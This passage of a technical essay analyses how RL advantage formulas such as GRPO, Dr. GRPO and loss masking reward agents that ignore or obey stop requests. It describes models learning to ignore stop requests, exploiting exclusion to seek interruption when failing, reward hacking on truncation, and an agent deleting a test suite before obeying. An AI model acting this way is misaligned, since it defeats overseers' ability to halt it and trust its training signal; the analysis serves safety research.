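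In a group where one agent ignored the stop request and succeeded, each obedient agent gets a mean-only advantage of −0.125, while its true advantage is −0.01. The agent that ignored the request gets +0.875 instead of +0.99. Dividing by the standard deviation doesn't remove the error. GRPO gives each obedient agent −0.378, but the true mean and standard deviation would give −0.10.

Yang and colleagues state that the estimate is unbiased before the program selects groups. An obedient episode has a 6.8% chance of being in a mixed group, where its advantage averages −0.129, and otherwise its advantage is zero. Its overall average is −0.00875, which is the true value of −0.01 shrunk toward zero by 12.5% because the group mean includes the episode's own reward.

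The effect of this bias on obedience therefore depends on how the program replaces the groups it discards. If it uses new prompts, obedient agents get larger penalties in the retained groups because the program has discarded the groups in which they got none, but the direction of the average update stays the same. If it samples the same prompt until a group is mixed, the larger penalties add up to a stronger push against obedience, relative to what the model learns from other tasks. The theorem also assumes that all episodes in a group have the same chance of success, so it applies to a request sent to all eight agents but not to one sent to a single agent.

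### Corrections that favour rare successes

Yang and colleagues propose a correction called History-Aware Adaptive Difficulty Weighting (HA-DW). It keeps a running estimate $C$ of the model's accuracy across recent batches and multiplies each advantage by

$$\lambda\,e^{\pm|\hat p-C|},$$

where $\lambda$ is a constant. If a group's success rate is below $C$, the exponent is positive for successes and negative for failures. Rare successes on hard prompts therefore count for more and the failures beside them count for less. For groups above $C$, the signs are reversed.

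HA-DW classes a stop request that the model usually obeys as a hard prompt. With $C=0.6$, $\lambda=1$ and one success in eight, the mean-only advantage of each obedient agent shrinks from −0.125 to −0.078. The advantage of the agent that ignored the request grows from +0.875 to +1.41, well above its true value of +0.99. In the one-parameter model with 99% obedience, almost all of the push towards ignoring the request comes from the rare success, so the push becomes about 60% stronger. HA-DW would therefore make the model lose its obedience faster, even though it reduces the visible penalty on obedience.

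The method helped on mathematics, where rare successes are usually worth learning from. It raised a 4-billion-parameter model's average on five benchmarks from 46.5% to 48.7% with GRPO and from 46.8% to 49.5% with DAPO. Replacing $C$ with a fixed threshold of 0.5 still gave 47.8% with GRPO. These gains may come as much from the extra weight on hard problems as from removing a bias.

Gan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Hard Prompts*, make a similar criticism of dynamic sampling. They prove that selecting mixed groups multiplies the average advantage of a failure by

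$$\frac{1}{1-(1-p)^{G-1}}$$

and that of a success by $1/(1-p^{G-1})$. For the stop request, these factors are 14.7 for obedient agents and almost exactly 1 for those that ignore it. Gan and colleagues conclude that on hard prompts the model learns to avoid the failures it has seen instead of building on its rare successes. But the factors describe the average retained episode, and the program retains only 6.8% of the obedient ones, so the total penalty on obedience doesn't change. Within each mixed group, the positive and negative advantages still balance.

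The proposed remedy, DA3PO, doubles the advantage of every success in groups where fewer than half of the episodes succeed. An 8-billion-parameter model trained with DA3PO averaged 46.89% on seven mathematics benchmarks, compared with 41.49% for DAPO. In the stop-request example, DA3PO would raise the advantage of the one agent that ignored the request from +2.646 to +5.29 and leave the obedient agents at −0.378. At 99% obedience, this would nearly double the push towards ignoring the request.

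## What removing the normalization terms changes

Dr. GRPO (short for "GRPO Done Right") keeps every group and changes the update formula, whereas dynamic sampling changes which groups a program trains on. Liu, Chen and colleagues introduced Dr. GRPO in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) to remove two divisions that they considered sources of bias. Removing them reduces the penalty on most interrupted episodes, but one with reward 0 in a mixed group still gets a negative advantage.

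### The two divisions

Let $L_i$ be the number of tokens the model wrote in episode $i$, $\bar r$ the group's mean reward, $\sigma$ its standard deviation and $s_i$ the episode's score vector. Before clipping, the original GRPO update is

$$\frac1G\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{L_i}\cdot\frac{r_i-\bar r}{\sigma}\,s_i.$$

Dr. GRPO drops the division by $\sigma$ and replaces $L_i$ with a constant, such as the maximum response length. This leaves the mean-only advantage $r_i-\bar r$, and tokens in the group with the same advantage get the same weight.

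Liu and colleagues call the result unbiased, meaning that the average update follows the gradient of the expected reward. Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, are slightly stricter and call it proportional to an unbiased estimate, because the group mean includes the episode's own reward. Neither sense of "unbiased" implies fairness to interrupted episodes, because an unbiased update still favours ignoring stop requests if the reward does.

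### Three sizes of penalty

A leave-one-out baseline, used in a method called RLOO, subtracts only the siblings' mean reward. For groups of eight, the advantages are:

| Group | Episode | GRPO | Mean-only | Leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven finish, one is interrupted | Interrupted | −2.646 | −0.875 | −1 |
| | Each success | +0.378 | +0.125 | +0.143 |
| Seven obey, one ignores the request and finishes | Each obedient agent | −0.378 | −0.125 | −0.143 |
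| | The agent that ignores it | +2.646 | +0.875 | +1 |

The last two columns always differ by the same factor. If $b_i$ is the siblings' mean, the rewards in the group add up to $G\bar r=r_i+(G-1)b_i$, so

$$r_i-\bar r=\frac{G-1}{G}\,(r_i-b_i).$$

With eight episodes the factor is 7/8, so raising the learning rate by a factor of 8/7 makes the two updates identical.

Neither of them is a constant multiple of the GRPO advantage, because $\sigma$ varies from group to group. Dividing by $\sigma$ multiplies the mean-only advantages by 3.02 in both groups above, but only by 2 in an evenly split group. The difference grows with group size. A lone interruption among 64 episodes gets −7.94 under GRPO and −0.98 under the mean-only formula, whose penalty never exceeds 1.

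### Success rate and arcsine

Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, derive what each formula maximises. If an episode's siblings are held fixed, the gap between its advantage for finishing and its advantage for scoring zero is always 1 with a leave-one-out baseline. In a group of eight, the gap is always 0.875 with the mean-only advantage, but under GRPO it depends on how many siblings succeed: it is 1.77 if three or four do, 2.11 if six do, and 2.65 if none or all seven do.

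Davis and Recht prove that the average update for a task equals the average gap multiplied by $\nabla p$, where $p$ is the model's success probability. A constant gap therefore gives the gradient of the success rate itself. For GRPO in very large groups, the average gap approaches $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, and

$$\frac{\nabla p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}=\nabla\left(2\arcsin\sqrt p\right).$$

GRPO then maximises the arcsine of the square root of the success rate, averaged over tasks. Thrampoulidis, Mahdavi and Deng (2025) reach the same result in *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* and point out that this function and the success rate have the same optimum, although training may take a different path to it. If a model can always finish a task by ignoring a stop request, the optimum under both objectives is a model that never obeys the request.

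The arcsine is steepest near 0 and 1, so GRPO gives extra weight to tasks that the model almost never or almost always completes. Liu and colleagues call this a difficulty bias. In very large groups, a given small improvement in success rate counts 2.3 times as much on a task with a 95% success rate as on one with 50%. In groups of eight, the factor is only about 1.3, partly because many groups on the easier task have identical rewards. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (2026) shows that in groups of up to 16, the standard deviation of a mixed group is at least 0.24. Since it is also at most 0.5, dividing by it can enlarge one group's advantages only about twice as much as another's.

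A rare interruption is penalized most heavily on a task that the model nearly always finishes. In groups of eight, GRPO gives a lone interruption 2.65 times the penalty of a failure in an evenly split group, and the mean-only formula gives it 1.75 times the penalty. If the interruption was a crash that the model couldn't influence, the extra weight adds noise. *RAGEN-2* proves that when advantages are divided by the standard deviation, the variance of a task's update has a lower bound inversely proportional to the task's reward variance. Other things being equal, this bound is about 13 times as high for a task that fails only because 2% of its episodes crash as for one that succeeds half the time.

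The same formulas show how quickly a model would lose its obedience when all eight agents receive the stop request. In the one-parameter model, where $\phi$ sets the probability of obeying, the average pushes are:

| Chance that an agent ignores the request and finishes | GRPO | Mean-only |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | −0.026 | −0.009 |
| 10% | −0.209 | −0.079 |
| 50% | −0.464 | −0.219 |

At a 1% success rate, the mean-only push is a third as strong as GRPO's. Much of that difference is scale, which a developer who switched formulas might offset by raising the learning rate. If the new rate made the two pushes equal at a 50% success rate, the mean-only push at 1% would still be about 29% weaker.

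### Short transcripts and long ones

Dividing by length matters more when an agent stops promptly. Suppose six of the eight agents rewriting the payment module succeed, one breaks a test after writing 2,000 tokens, and one obeys a stop request after 200. Under GRPO, both zero-reward episodes have an advantage of −1.732. Dividing by length gives −0.00087 per token for the agent that broke the test and −0.0087 for the one that stopped, which is ten times the penalty per token. If the failing agent had instead used up a budget of 20,000 tokens, the ratio would have been 100 to 1.

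Dr. GRPO removes this difference, and so does DAPO, which divides by the total number of tokens in the group (Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota, 2026, *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*).

Dividing by length also breaks the rule that a baseline doesn't change the average update. The rule holds only if the baseline's multiplier doesn't depend on what the model writes, and $1/L_i$ does depend on it. Return to the model that obeys nine stop requests in ten and finishes the task in 80% of the cases where it ignores one. Let obeying take 200 tokens and ignoring take 2,000, and scale the weights so that a 2,000-token transcript counts once and a 200-token transcript ten times. The average push on $\phi$ is then:

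| Baseline | Constant divisor | Division by length |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.072 | −0.072 |
| 0.08 | −0.072 | −0.137 |
| 0.8 | −0.072 | −0.720 |

With division by length, the comparison within the group penalizes halting even when the reward doesn't. Suppose that ignoring the request never led to a finished task, so both choices scored 0, while siblings without a request gave a baseline of 0.8. With a constant divisor, the average push toward halting would be zero. With division by length, it would be −0.648, because a long failure gets a smaller penalty per token than a short halt. In this case, Dr. GRPO removes the added incentive to ignore the request.

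Researchers disagree about how much this division affects the length of ordinary answers. Liu and colleagues compared GRPO with Dr. GRPO by training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems. Under GRPO, responses kept getting longer after the reward began to level off. Dr. GRPO limited this growth and made wrong answers substantially shorter on the test benchmarks, without a loss of accuracy. Dr. GRPO removes both divisions at once, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of either.

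Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues (2025), in *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, object that a longer response increases the sum over tokens as well as the length it is divided by. They attribute the pressure toward longer responses to the token that ends a response. A negative advantage makes that token less likely, so the model tends to keep writing. This effect doesn't require division by length, and Dr. GRPO doesn't remove it. An agent that has just agreed to stop must end its turn as part of obeying, and the penalty makes it less likely to do so.

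*Cliff* (2026) argues that GRPO lengthens responses only when correct ones are longer than incorrect ones. Without division by length, the advantages on all the tokens in a group add up to

$$\sqrt{k(G-k)}\,\left(\bar L_+-\bar L_-\right),$$

where $\bar L_+$ and $\bar L_-$ are the average lengths of the successes and the zeros. In mathematics, wrong answers are often the longer ones. Fatemi and colleagues measured averages of about 3,500 tokens for correct answers and 11,500 for incorrect ones from a 1.5-billion-parameter model on MATH-500. An early halt reverses the pattern, since the transcript with reward 0 is much shorter than the successful ones. By this calculation, stop requests obeyed early would push the model towards longer transcripts even under Dr. GRPO.

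*Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) considers the length bias in GRPO minor because the positive and negative contributions to each update roughly balance. That balance may hold for average answer length, but it is less likely to hold for an agreement to stop, which seldom receives positive weight.

Removing the length division can make the gradient noisier. *VL Norm* (2025) shows that, under its assumptions, the gradient varies at least as much, relative to its average size, with Dr. GRPO's constant divisor as with GRPO's division by length.

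### Why the sign survives

Dr. GRPO stops dividing by $\sigma$ and $L_i$. Both are positive, so this changes the size of the penalty and how it is distributed over groups and tokens, but not its sign.

The average over many groups is less simple, because their updates can point in different directions. Davis and Recht note that maximising the arcsine is equivalent to maximising the success rate when there is a single task, and that the two can differ only when there are several. A random event that affects a whole group has the same effect as a second task.

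Suppose a grader gives partial credit, and an outage hits all eight agents in 10% of groups. A careful agent saves its work regularly and scores 0.95 without an outage and 0.8 with one. A hasty agent scores 1 without an outage and 0 with one. On average, the careful agent scores 0.935 and the hasty one 0.9. In groups with four agents of each kind, subtracting only the group mean gives the careful agents an advantage of −0.025 without an outage and +0.4 with one, which averages +0.0175. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, which scales these advantages to −1 and +1 and makes their average −0.8. It therefore reinforces the hasty agents' behaviour, although the careful agents score higher on average.

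Bereket and Leskovec found a distortion of this kind in models trained to predict the probability of an uncertain event. All the predictions in a group were scored against the same random outcome, and the reward was the logarithm of the probability the model had given that outcome. A 4-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO to predict the results of gene experiments became extremely overconfident, and its stated probabilities differed from the actual frequencies by 29 percentage points on average. Without division by the standard deviation, the gap was under 4 points.

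*AlphaBet* (2026), a report on agents that forecast events, omits the division for this reason. It proves that the division can make forecasts overconfident, flatten them, or shift probability from one outcome to another, depending on how much the rewards vary under each outcome.

### The case for scaling

Ge, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Why GRPO Needs Normalization*, defend dividing by the standard deviation as an adaptive step size. A long training step can overshoot where the objective curves sharply, but longer steps are safe where it curves gently. They prove that near the current model, the curvature of a task's success rate is at most proportional to the standard deviation of its reward. Dividing by that standard deviation therefore gives longer steps on tasks where the success rate curves gently.

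The convergence analysis assumes exact gradients, a single correct answer to each question, a simple log-linear policy, and gradients for different questions that don't interfere. Under these assumptions, GRPO has a tighter convergence bound than the mean-only method if the average standard deviation over tasks and training steps is below 0.4. A tighter bound doesn't show that GRPO actually converges faster. The assumption that gradients don't interfere held approximately at the start of a real training run but not at the end.

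In experiments on GSM8K with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, GRPO and the mean-only version performed alike for the first 100 iterations. By iteration 300, GRPO led by about 3 percentage points on easier problems and 7 on harder ones, and the lead then narrowed. With a 7-billion-parameter model that could already solve most of its training problems, the difference disappeared. This fits the explanation that scaling the advantages helps when the tasks still being learned vary in difficulty.

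Ge and colleagues also propose IS-GRPO, which selects questions in proportion to their standard deviation and then divides by it. The two factors cancel, so the average update follows the plain success rate again. A stop request that the model nearly always obeys would come up less often but have a larger effect each time.

Bay and Yearick compared the methods in a simulation with 6,000 tasks, each with its own one-parameter policy and a starting success rate drawn from the Big-Math data. They ran 150 steps with groups of eight. Tasks with success rates below 10% or above 90% contributed 17.0% of the total gradient under GRPO and 14.3% under Dr. GRPO. For very large groups, they had calculated shares of 24.7% for GRPO and 13.9% for Dr. GRPO. The hardest quarter of tasks reached an average success rate of 0.99 under GRPO and 0.88 under Dr. GRPO.

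At equal learning rates, Dr. GRPO's steps are at most half as long, so part of that gap may come from step size. The simulation also contained no language model, and learning one task couldn't help or harm another. Still, if the hard tasks were stop requests that the model usually obeys, the model would become disobedient faster under GRPO than under Dr. GRPO.

Results with language models don't clearly favour either keeping or removing the division by the standard deviation. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) used Countdown, a puzzle about combining numbers to reach a target. Dividing lowered a 1.5-billion-parameter model's average accuracy from 85% to 60%, but a 3-billion-parameter model scored 86% with it and 84% without. *Magistral* (2025), a report from Mistral, found no significant difference between dividing by each group's standard deviation, dividing by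 the minibatch's and not dividing.

*Part I* (2025), a study of common training techniques, found a clear advantage in subtracting the group's mean but dividing by the whole batch's standard deviation. All groups in a batch then share one divisor, so a lone interruption keeps the relative weight it has under the mean-only formula.

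## Leaving interrupted episodes out of the update

A program can remove the penalty on an interrupted episode by leaving that episode's tokens out of the update. Developers call this masking and use it mostly for answers that hit a length limit. In loss-only masking, the program computes every advantage as usual, then sets the interrupted episode's weight to zero. In full exclusion, the program drops the episode before computing the group's mean and standard deviation.

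Suppose four of eight agents finish the task, two submit patches that break a test, and interruptions end the other two. The advantages are:

| Episode | No masking | Loss-only masking | Full exclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each success | +1 | +1 | +0.707 |
| Each failure | −1 | −1 | −1.414 |
| Each interruption | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Sum over the group | 0 | +2 | 0 |

Fully excluding the interrupted episodes leaves a group of six with four successes, so the two formulas give an advantage of $\sqrt{2/4}$ for each success and $-\sqrt{4/2}$ for each failure. The failures get a larger penalty because the success rate is now two thirds instead of one half.

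Loss-only masking leaves the weights unbalanced. The successes add up to +4 and the failures to −2, so the update tends to make uninterrupted episodes more likely as a class and, since probabilities sum to one, interrupted episodes less likely. This happens even though the update applies no negative advantage to the interrupted episodes.

### Seven obedient agents and one that finishes

This imbalance matters most when all eight agents receive a stop request, seven obey, and one ignores it and finishes. Loss-only masking changes each obedient agent's advantage from −0.378 to 0 but leaves the eighth agent's at +2.646. In the one-parameter model with 99% obedience, the seven obedient agents contribute only 1% of the group's push on $\phi$, the parameter that sets the probability of obeying. Masking removes that 1% and leaves the 99% that comes from the agent that ignored the request.

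When full exclusion leaves a single episode, its reward equals the group mean, so its advantage is 0 and there is no gradient. If two agents ignore the request and one of them breaks a test, their advantages are +1 and −1. Both refused to stop, so their effects on $\phi$ cancel. In this model, full exclusion never changes the probability of obeying, because it compares refusals only with other refusals.

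Loss-only masking works better when only one agent receives the request than when the whole group does. In the earlier example of a model that obeys nine requests in ten, siblings without a request give a baseline of 0.8. With the mean-only advantage, the average push of −0.072 comes entirely from obedient episodes, so masking them removes it. When every agent in the group receives the request, the baseline is 0.08 and masking removes only a tenth of the push, leaving −0.0648. A developer who tested loss-only masking only on isolated requests could wrongly conclude that it also protects obedience to instructions the whole group receives.

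### Which version the libraries implement

The GRPO trainer in Hugging Face's TRL library (*grpo_trainer.py*) implements loss-only masking. Its `mask_truncated_completions` option excludes the tokens of any answer that doesn't end with an end-of-text or padding token from the loss. The rewards of these answers still count in the group's mean and standard deviation.

The option doesn't cover episodes in which the agent obeys a stop request. When the agent acknowledges the request and ends its turn, it writes an end-of-text token, so the program treats the transcript as complete and gives it the usual negative advantage.

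A developer might instead try to exclude the episode by having the reward function return no value, which the code allows. By default, the code sums the remaining rewards, so with only one reward function the total is 0, the same as for a failure. A second mode normalizes each function's rewards separately before summing them. In that mode, the missing value is left out of the group's statistics and the episode's advantage is zero, which amounts to full exclusion. The code then rescales the advantages across the batch.

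Unsloth's *Advanced RL Documentation* lists the same option, which is off by default in its fine-tuning library. SWIFT's *DAPO* page describes a similar filter that keeps truncated answers out of the loss. By contrast, MintAct fully excludes environment failures because it masks them before computing the group statistics.

### What each version optimises

Let $i$ again be the probability that an episode is interrupted and $p$ the probability of success if it isn't, so the expected reward is $(1-i)\,p$. In *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report*, He, Liu and colleagues (2025) split the accuracy of length-limited answers in the same way, into the probability that an answer fits within the limit and the accuracy of the answers that fit.

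Under full exclusion, the mean reward of the remaining episodes in a large group is $p$, so each has a mean-only advantage of $R-p$. Interrupted episodes have $R=0$, so the average of $R\,s$ over all episodes comes entirely from uninterrupted ones and equals $\nabla[(1-i)\,p]$. The uninterrupted episodes' score vectors contribute $\nabla(1-i)$ to the average over all episodes. The average update per remaining episode is therefore

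$$\mathbb{E}\big[(R-p)\,s\mid\text{not interrupted}\big]=\frac{\nabla\big[(1-i)\,p\big]-p\,\nabla(1-i)}{1-i}=\nabla p.$$

Full exclusion therefore maximises the probability of success conditional on not being interrupted. For a single task, the direction is the same in small groups, as long as at least two episodes sometimes remain after exclusion. Dividing by the standard deviation changes the weight of each task, as in Davis and Recht's arcsine result, but training still raises $p$.

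The same calculation works for loss-only masking, where the interrupted episodes' zeros lower the baseline from $p$ to $(1-i)\,p$. Every uninterrupted episode then gets an advantage that is $ip$ higher than under full exclusion, which favours avoiding interruption. If the program divides by the full group size in each case, the average updates in large groups are:

| Treatment | Average update |
|---|---|
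| No masking | $(1-i)\,\nabla p-p\,\nabla i$ |
| Loss-only masking | $(1-i)\,\nabla p-i\,p\,\nabla i$ |
| Full exclusion | $(1-i)\,\nabla p$ |

Loss-only masking multiplies the direct incentive to avoid interruption by $i$, the fraction of episodes that are interrupted. Only 1% of the incentive remains when 1% of episodes are interrupted, but 99% remains when the model obeys nearly every request the group receives and 99% of episodes are interrupted as a result.

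For crashes that the model can't influence, $\nabla i$ is zero and all three updates point in the same direction. Masking then removes only the noise from penalizing episodes that happened to be running when a machine failed.

Masking also corrects the bias towards haste in the earlier example of a 1% crash risk per step. Full exclusion favours the careful agent because it succeeds in 95% of its uninterrupted episodes, compared with 75% for the hasty agent. Loss-only masking also favours the careful agent. With a baseline of 0.66, halfway between the two agents' overall success rates, the careful agent's advantage averages $0.67\times(0.95-0.66)$, or 0.19, compared with 0.08 for the hasty agent.

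### Interruption as an escape from failure

Maximising conditional success creates a loophole, because $p$ also rises when interruptions remove attempts that were going badly. In the group of four successes, two failures and two interruptions, full exclusion gives each failure an advantage of −1.414. If one of those failed attempts had been interrupted first, its advantage would have been 0.

A model can gain from an interruption even when the attempt might have succeeded. Suppose interruptions remove a few attempts that each had a probability $q$ of succeeding. If $q$ is below the model's average success rate $p$, the success rate among the remaining attempts rises. As the worst attempts are removed, the average keeps rising, and attempts whose chances were above it can fall below it.

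For example, suppose attempts at a task reach a point where the chance of success is 90%, 60% or 30%, each in a third of cases, and the model can trigger an interruption there. At first it never does, so its success rate is 60%. Full exclusion favours interruption in the 30% cases. Once the model interrupts all of these, the remaining attempts have an average success rate of 75%. The 60% cases are now below average, so training favours interruption in those too.

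With loss-only masking, the threshold is the success rate over all attempts, including the interrupted ones. It falls to 50% once the worst third are interrupted, so the 60% cases stay above it and the process stops. Without masking, interruption never pays, because continuing always has some chance of a reward. If training follows these incentives to the end, the results are:

| Treatment | Attempts interrupted | Success rate among the rest | Tasks finished |
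|---|---|---|---|
| No masking | none | 60% | 60% |
| Loss-only masking | one third | 75% | 50% |
| Full exclusion | two thirds | 90% | 30% |

A model can cause an interruption without planning to, for example by writing until it reaches the token limit, starting a program that fills the machine's memory, or asking the user whether it should stop. If such behaviour is more common in attempts that are going badly, excluding interrupted episodes entirely spares those attempts a penalty, and the behaviour can become more frequent.

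The loophole could also teach the model to obey stop requests when it is struggling and ignore them when it is close to finishing. Suppose one agent in a group of eight receives a stop request, and its siblings finish 80% of the time. Under full exclusion, obeying has an advantage of 0. If the agent is almost done and has a 95% chance of success, ignoring the request has an expected mean-only advantage of about +0.13. If it is stuck and has a 50% chance, ignoring the request has an expected advantage of about −0.26. The one-parameter model leaves out this effect because it assumes the same chance of success after every request.

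Full exclusion trains on the score from uninterrupted episodes, which Leike and colleagues warned against. They wanted agents that neither seek nor avoid interruption. Full exclusion removes the direct incentive to avoid interruption but gives a struggling agent a reason to seek it.

They also noted that the score can break if the agent knows in advance whether it will be interrupted. A stop request gives it that knowledge. An agent about to obey could first delete the test suite, and the program would then exclude the transcript containing the deletion. With either version of masking, the rewards don't teach the model to leave its work in a safe state before it stops.

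### Evidence from truncated answers

The best evidence on masking comes from answers cut off at a length limit. By default, *DAPO* gave these the reward for a wrong answer, which could penalise sound reasoning just for being long. The first of its five changes to GRPO was overlong filtering, which removes truncated answers from the loss. *DAPO* reports that filtering made training more stable and raised the AIME 2024 score from 30% to 36%.

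According to verl's documentation, most DAPO experiments, including the best one, didn't use overlong filtering, because it overlapped with a separate penalty that grows as an answer nears the length limit. verl's own DAPO recipe leaves the filtering out.

*VL Norm* later compared versions of DAPO that used filtering, the gradual length penalty or neither, with a 3-billion-parameter model on the arithmetic puzzle Countdown. Neither filtering nor the penalty improved accuracy. Filtering produced the longest responses, probably because overlong responses were no longer penalized, and the gradual penalty produced the shortest.

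He et al. tested loss-only masking and full exclusion directly. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on groups of 16 answers with a limit of about 8,000 tokens. In a similar run without masking, about 40% of answers initially exceeded the limit. Over the first 100 steps, this share fell sharply and overall accuracy rose, but accuracy among the answers that fit within the limit dropped. The model was mostly learning to avoid truncation, and its completed answers improved only later.

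With full exclusion, accuracy among completed answers kept rising, but the share of truncated answers also rose steadily and overall accuracy fell. He et al. call this "a form of reward hacking". Loss-only masking gave results between those of full exclusion and no masking, the same order as in the example with three kinds of attempt.

The experiment's result is consistent with the model using the loophole but doesn't prove that it did. Full exclusion also removes the pressure to be brief, so answers could have grown longer whether or not they were going wrong. Distinguishing the two explanations would require continuing the truncated answers and checking whether they fail more often than the others.

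Masking had no lasting benefit in these tests. With a limit of about 32,000 tokens, where truncation is rare, all three versions reached the same accuracy on AIME 2024. The unmasked model used fewer tokens, and its answers could still grow longer in later training with a higher limit. He and colleagues therefore left masking out of their final recipe. They suggest that full exclusion may have failed to help partly because more answers were being truncated, which left fewer to train on.

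*Don't Exclude Rollouts From Your RL Training Runs*, a blog post by kalomaze, argues against masking in general. Users don't discard a model's overlong answers, so a model trained without them isn't trained for the conditions it will face. Masking, in kalomaze's words, is "the absence of pressure", and developers who want shorter answers should reward them. The post also criticises DAPO's loss-only masking because the masked answers still affect the baseline.

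kalomaze's example is Open-R1, a Hugging Face project that considered overlong filtering essential for stability. Its rewards rose during training while its benchmark results got worse. The project reported that larger batches solved the problem. kalomaze suspects that the filtering caused it, since harder problems need longer answers, but concedes that too many other causes are possible to prove this.

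This objection is weaker for stop requests. Developers usually want some pressure against the behaviour that led to a zero for an overlong answer, but they want none against obeying a stop request, and masking is meant to remove it. However, loss-only masking can leave most of that pressure in place, while full exclusion adds a new incentive that depends on how well the attempt is going.

### Masking in agent training

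Results from agents are more favourable to masking. Dong, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *IMAgent*, trained an agent that answers questions about images by zooming in or looking at them again. They sampled eight episodes per question and allowed at most five tool interactions in each. They masked the whole episode if it exceeded this limit or the length limit, or if it ended without an answer.

Without the mask, a 7-billion-parameter agent's score on detailed questions about several images fell from 49.21% to 46.23%, and its score on V\*, a test of finding small details in one image, fell from 88.48% to 84.29%. Its score on BLINK, a more general test with several images, barely changed, from 56.4% to 56.7%. Dong and colleagues explain that penalising overlong episodes discourages the long interactions that detailed questions need. In He and colleagues' experiment, however, the model could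 shorten its answers without losing accuracy. Masking may therefore help most when the behaviour that makes episodes reach the limit is useful for the task.

Chen, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *AgentCPM-Explore*, filter episodes by the cause of failure when training a 4-billion-parameter search agent:

- If a failure appears to come from the environment, for example because a tool timed out or a server returned an error, the program removes the episode from the batch or gives it a neutral reward.
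- If the agent made a formatting error, such as an unreadable tool call, the program masks the episode.
- If a failed episode ran for too many turns, the program discards it, because the mistake could be anywhere in it. It also leaves out very short successes, which have little left to teach.

The agent's performance got worse during training when the team removed either the formatting filter or the filter for very long and very short episodes. The team thinks penalties on correct steps in failed episodes made the agent avoid useful exploration. It also reports that training collapsed quickly in early runs with unreliable tools. Those runs used a different set-up, so they are weaker evidence for the environment filter.

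The rule for long episodes is an especially direct form of the loophole, because it discards long failures but keeps long successes. An agent is penalized for giving a wrong answer just before the turn limit, but not for continuing past the limit and then failing. Continuing can therefore only help the agent, however poor its chances. *AgentCPM-Explore* doesn't report that its agent learned to do this.

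The environment filter is safer as long as the agent can't cause the errors that the filter looks for. The agent can't use a server error to escape a penalty if the error would have occurred anyway. Timeouts are less clear, because an agent can cause one by requesting something slow. If the filter removes failed episodes with timeouts but keeps successful ones, making slow requests protects the agent from being penalized when it fails.

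## Giving interruption its own penalty or credit

A designer can keep interrupted episodes in the update, rather than masking them, and give them their own reward, such as a penalty for ending in an interruption or a credit for stopping when asked. Under GRPO, the size of that reward often makes no difference, because in many groups only its rank among the other rewards matters.

### Groups with two reward values

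If the rewards in a group take only two values, shifting and rescaling them to 0 and 1 leaves GRPO's advantages unchanged. The advantages therefore depend only on how many episodes get the higher value, however far apart the two values are.

Suppose eight agents are rewriting the payment module. Seven break a test and score 0, and the eighth is interrupted and receives a penalty. With a penalty of 0.01, the interrupted episode gets an advantage of −2.646 and each failure gets +0.378. A penalty of 1 gives the same advantages, except that a denominator constant of $10^{-6}$ shrinks those for the 0.01 penalty by about 0.03%.

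Dr. GRPO's mean-only advantage does depend on the size of the penalty. The interrupted episode gets an advantage of −0.00875 for the small penalty and −0.875 for the large one.

*GDPO* (Liu, Dong et al., 2026) describes the same loss of information when a program adds several rewards together. With two episodes and two rewards of 0 or 1 each, the pairs of totals (0, 1), (0, 2) and (1, 2) produce identical advantages. So when one episode meets neither goal, the other gets the same reinforcement whether it meets one goal or both.

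Credits behave the same way. Suppose all eight agents receive a stop request, seven obey for a credit of 0.1, and one ignores it and finishes for a reward of 1. Each obedient agent gets an advantage of −0.378 and the other gets +2.646, the same as without the credit. Raising the credit to 0.99 doesn't change these advantages. At a credit of 1 they are all zero, and at 1.01 the signs flip but the magnitudes stay the same as before, so the obedient agents get +0.378 and the other gets −2.646.

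A penalty also affects the interrupted episode's siblings. In the group with seven broken patches, GRPO reinforces all seven because they scored better than the interrupted episode. Garg, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *CoRPO*, object that the group mean can give a failed attempt a positive advantage if the other attempts were worse. They raise the baseline to a fixed correctness threshold whenever the group mean falls below it. With a threshold of 0 and a penalty of 1, the seven failures would get an advantage of 0 and the interrupted episode would get −1.

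The choice of threshold matters, however. At 0.5, if eight agents all obeyed a request and received a reward of 0, each would get an advantage of −0.5, whereas GRPO would give each of them 0. Garg and colleagues tested the method on models that rate candidate solutions to mathematics and coding problems. Models trained with it on one subject did better on the other than models trained with GRPO, but the experiments didn't involve interruptions.

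### Groups with three reward values

The size of a penalty or credit starts to matter once a group contains a third value. Suppose six agents finish the payment module, one breaks a test, and one stops because its user asked it to. The advantages then depend on the reward for stopping:

| Reward for stopping | Agent that stopped | Agent that broke a test | Each success | Agent that stopped, mean-only |
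|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −2.335 | −0.898 | +0.539 | −1.625 |
| −0.01 | −1.744 | −1.721 | +0.577 | −0.759 |
| 0 | −1.732 | −1.732 | +0.577 | −0.750 |
| 0.1 | −1.608 | −1.850 | +0.576 | −0.663 |
| 0.857 | 0 | −2.619 | +0.436 | 0 |
| 1 | +0.378 | −2.646 | +0.378 | +0.125 |

A penalty of 1 on stopping roughly halves the penalty on the broken patch, because it increases the standard deviation of the rewards. A credit for stopping increases the penalty on the broken patch.

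The sign follows a simple rule. Suppose $m$ of the $G$ agents stop for a credit $\kappa$, and the others have a mean reward of $b$. The difference between the credit and the group mean is

$$\kappa-\frac{m\kappa+(G-m)\,b}{G}=\frac{G-m}{G}\,(\kappa-b).$$

Stopping therefore gets a positive advantage only if the credit exceeds the average reward of the agents that didn't stop. In the table, that average is 6/7, or 0.857.

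Averaged over many groups, GRPO and the mean-only formula have different thresholds for favouring obedience. The model in the earlier example finishes 80% of the time when it ignores a request. In groups where seven agents obey and one doesn't, with any credit between 0 and 1, the parameter $\phi$, which sets the probability of obeying, moves by −0.331 if the eighth agent finishes and by +0.331 if it fails. The average change is −0.198, compared with −0.265 without a credit, and it is the same whether the credit is 0.01 or 0.99. With a credit in that range, these groups favour obedience on average only if ignoring the request fails more than half the time.

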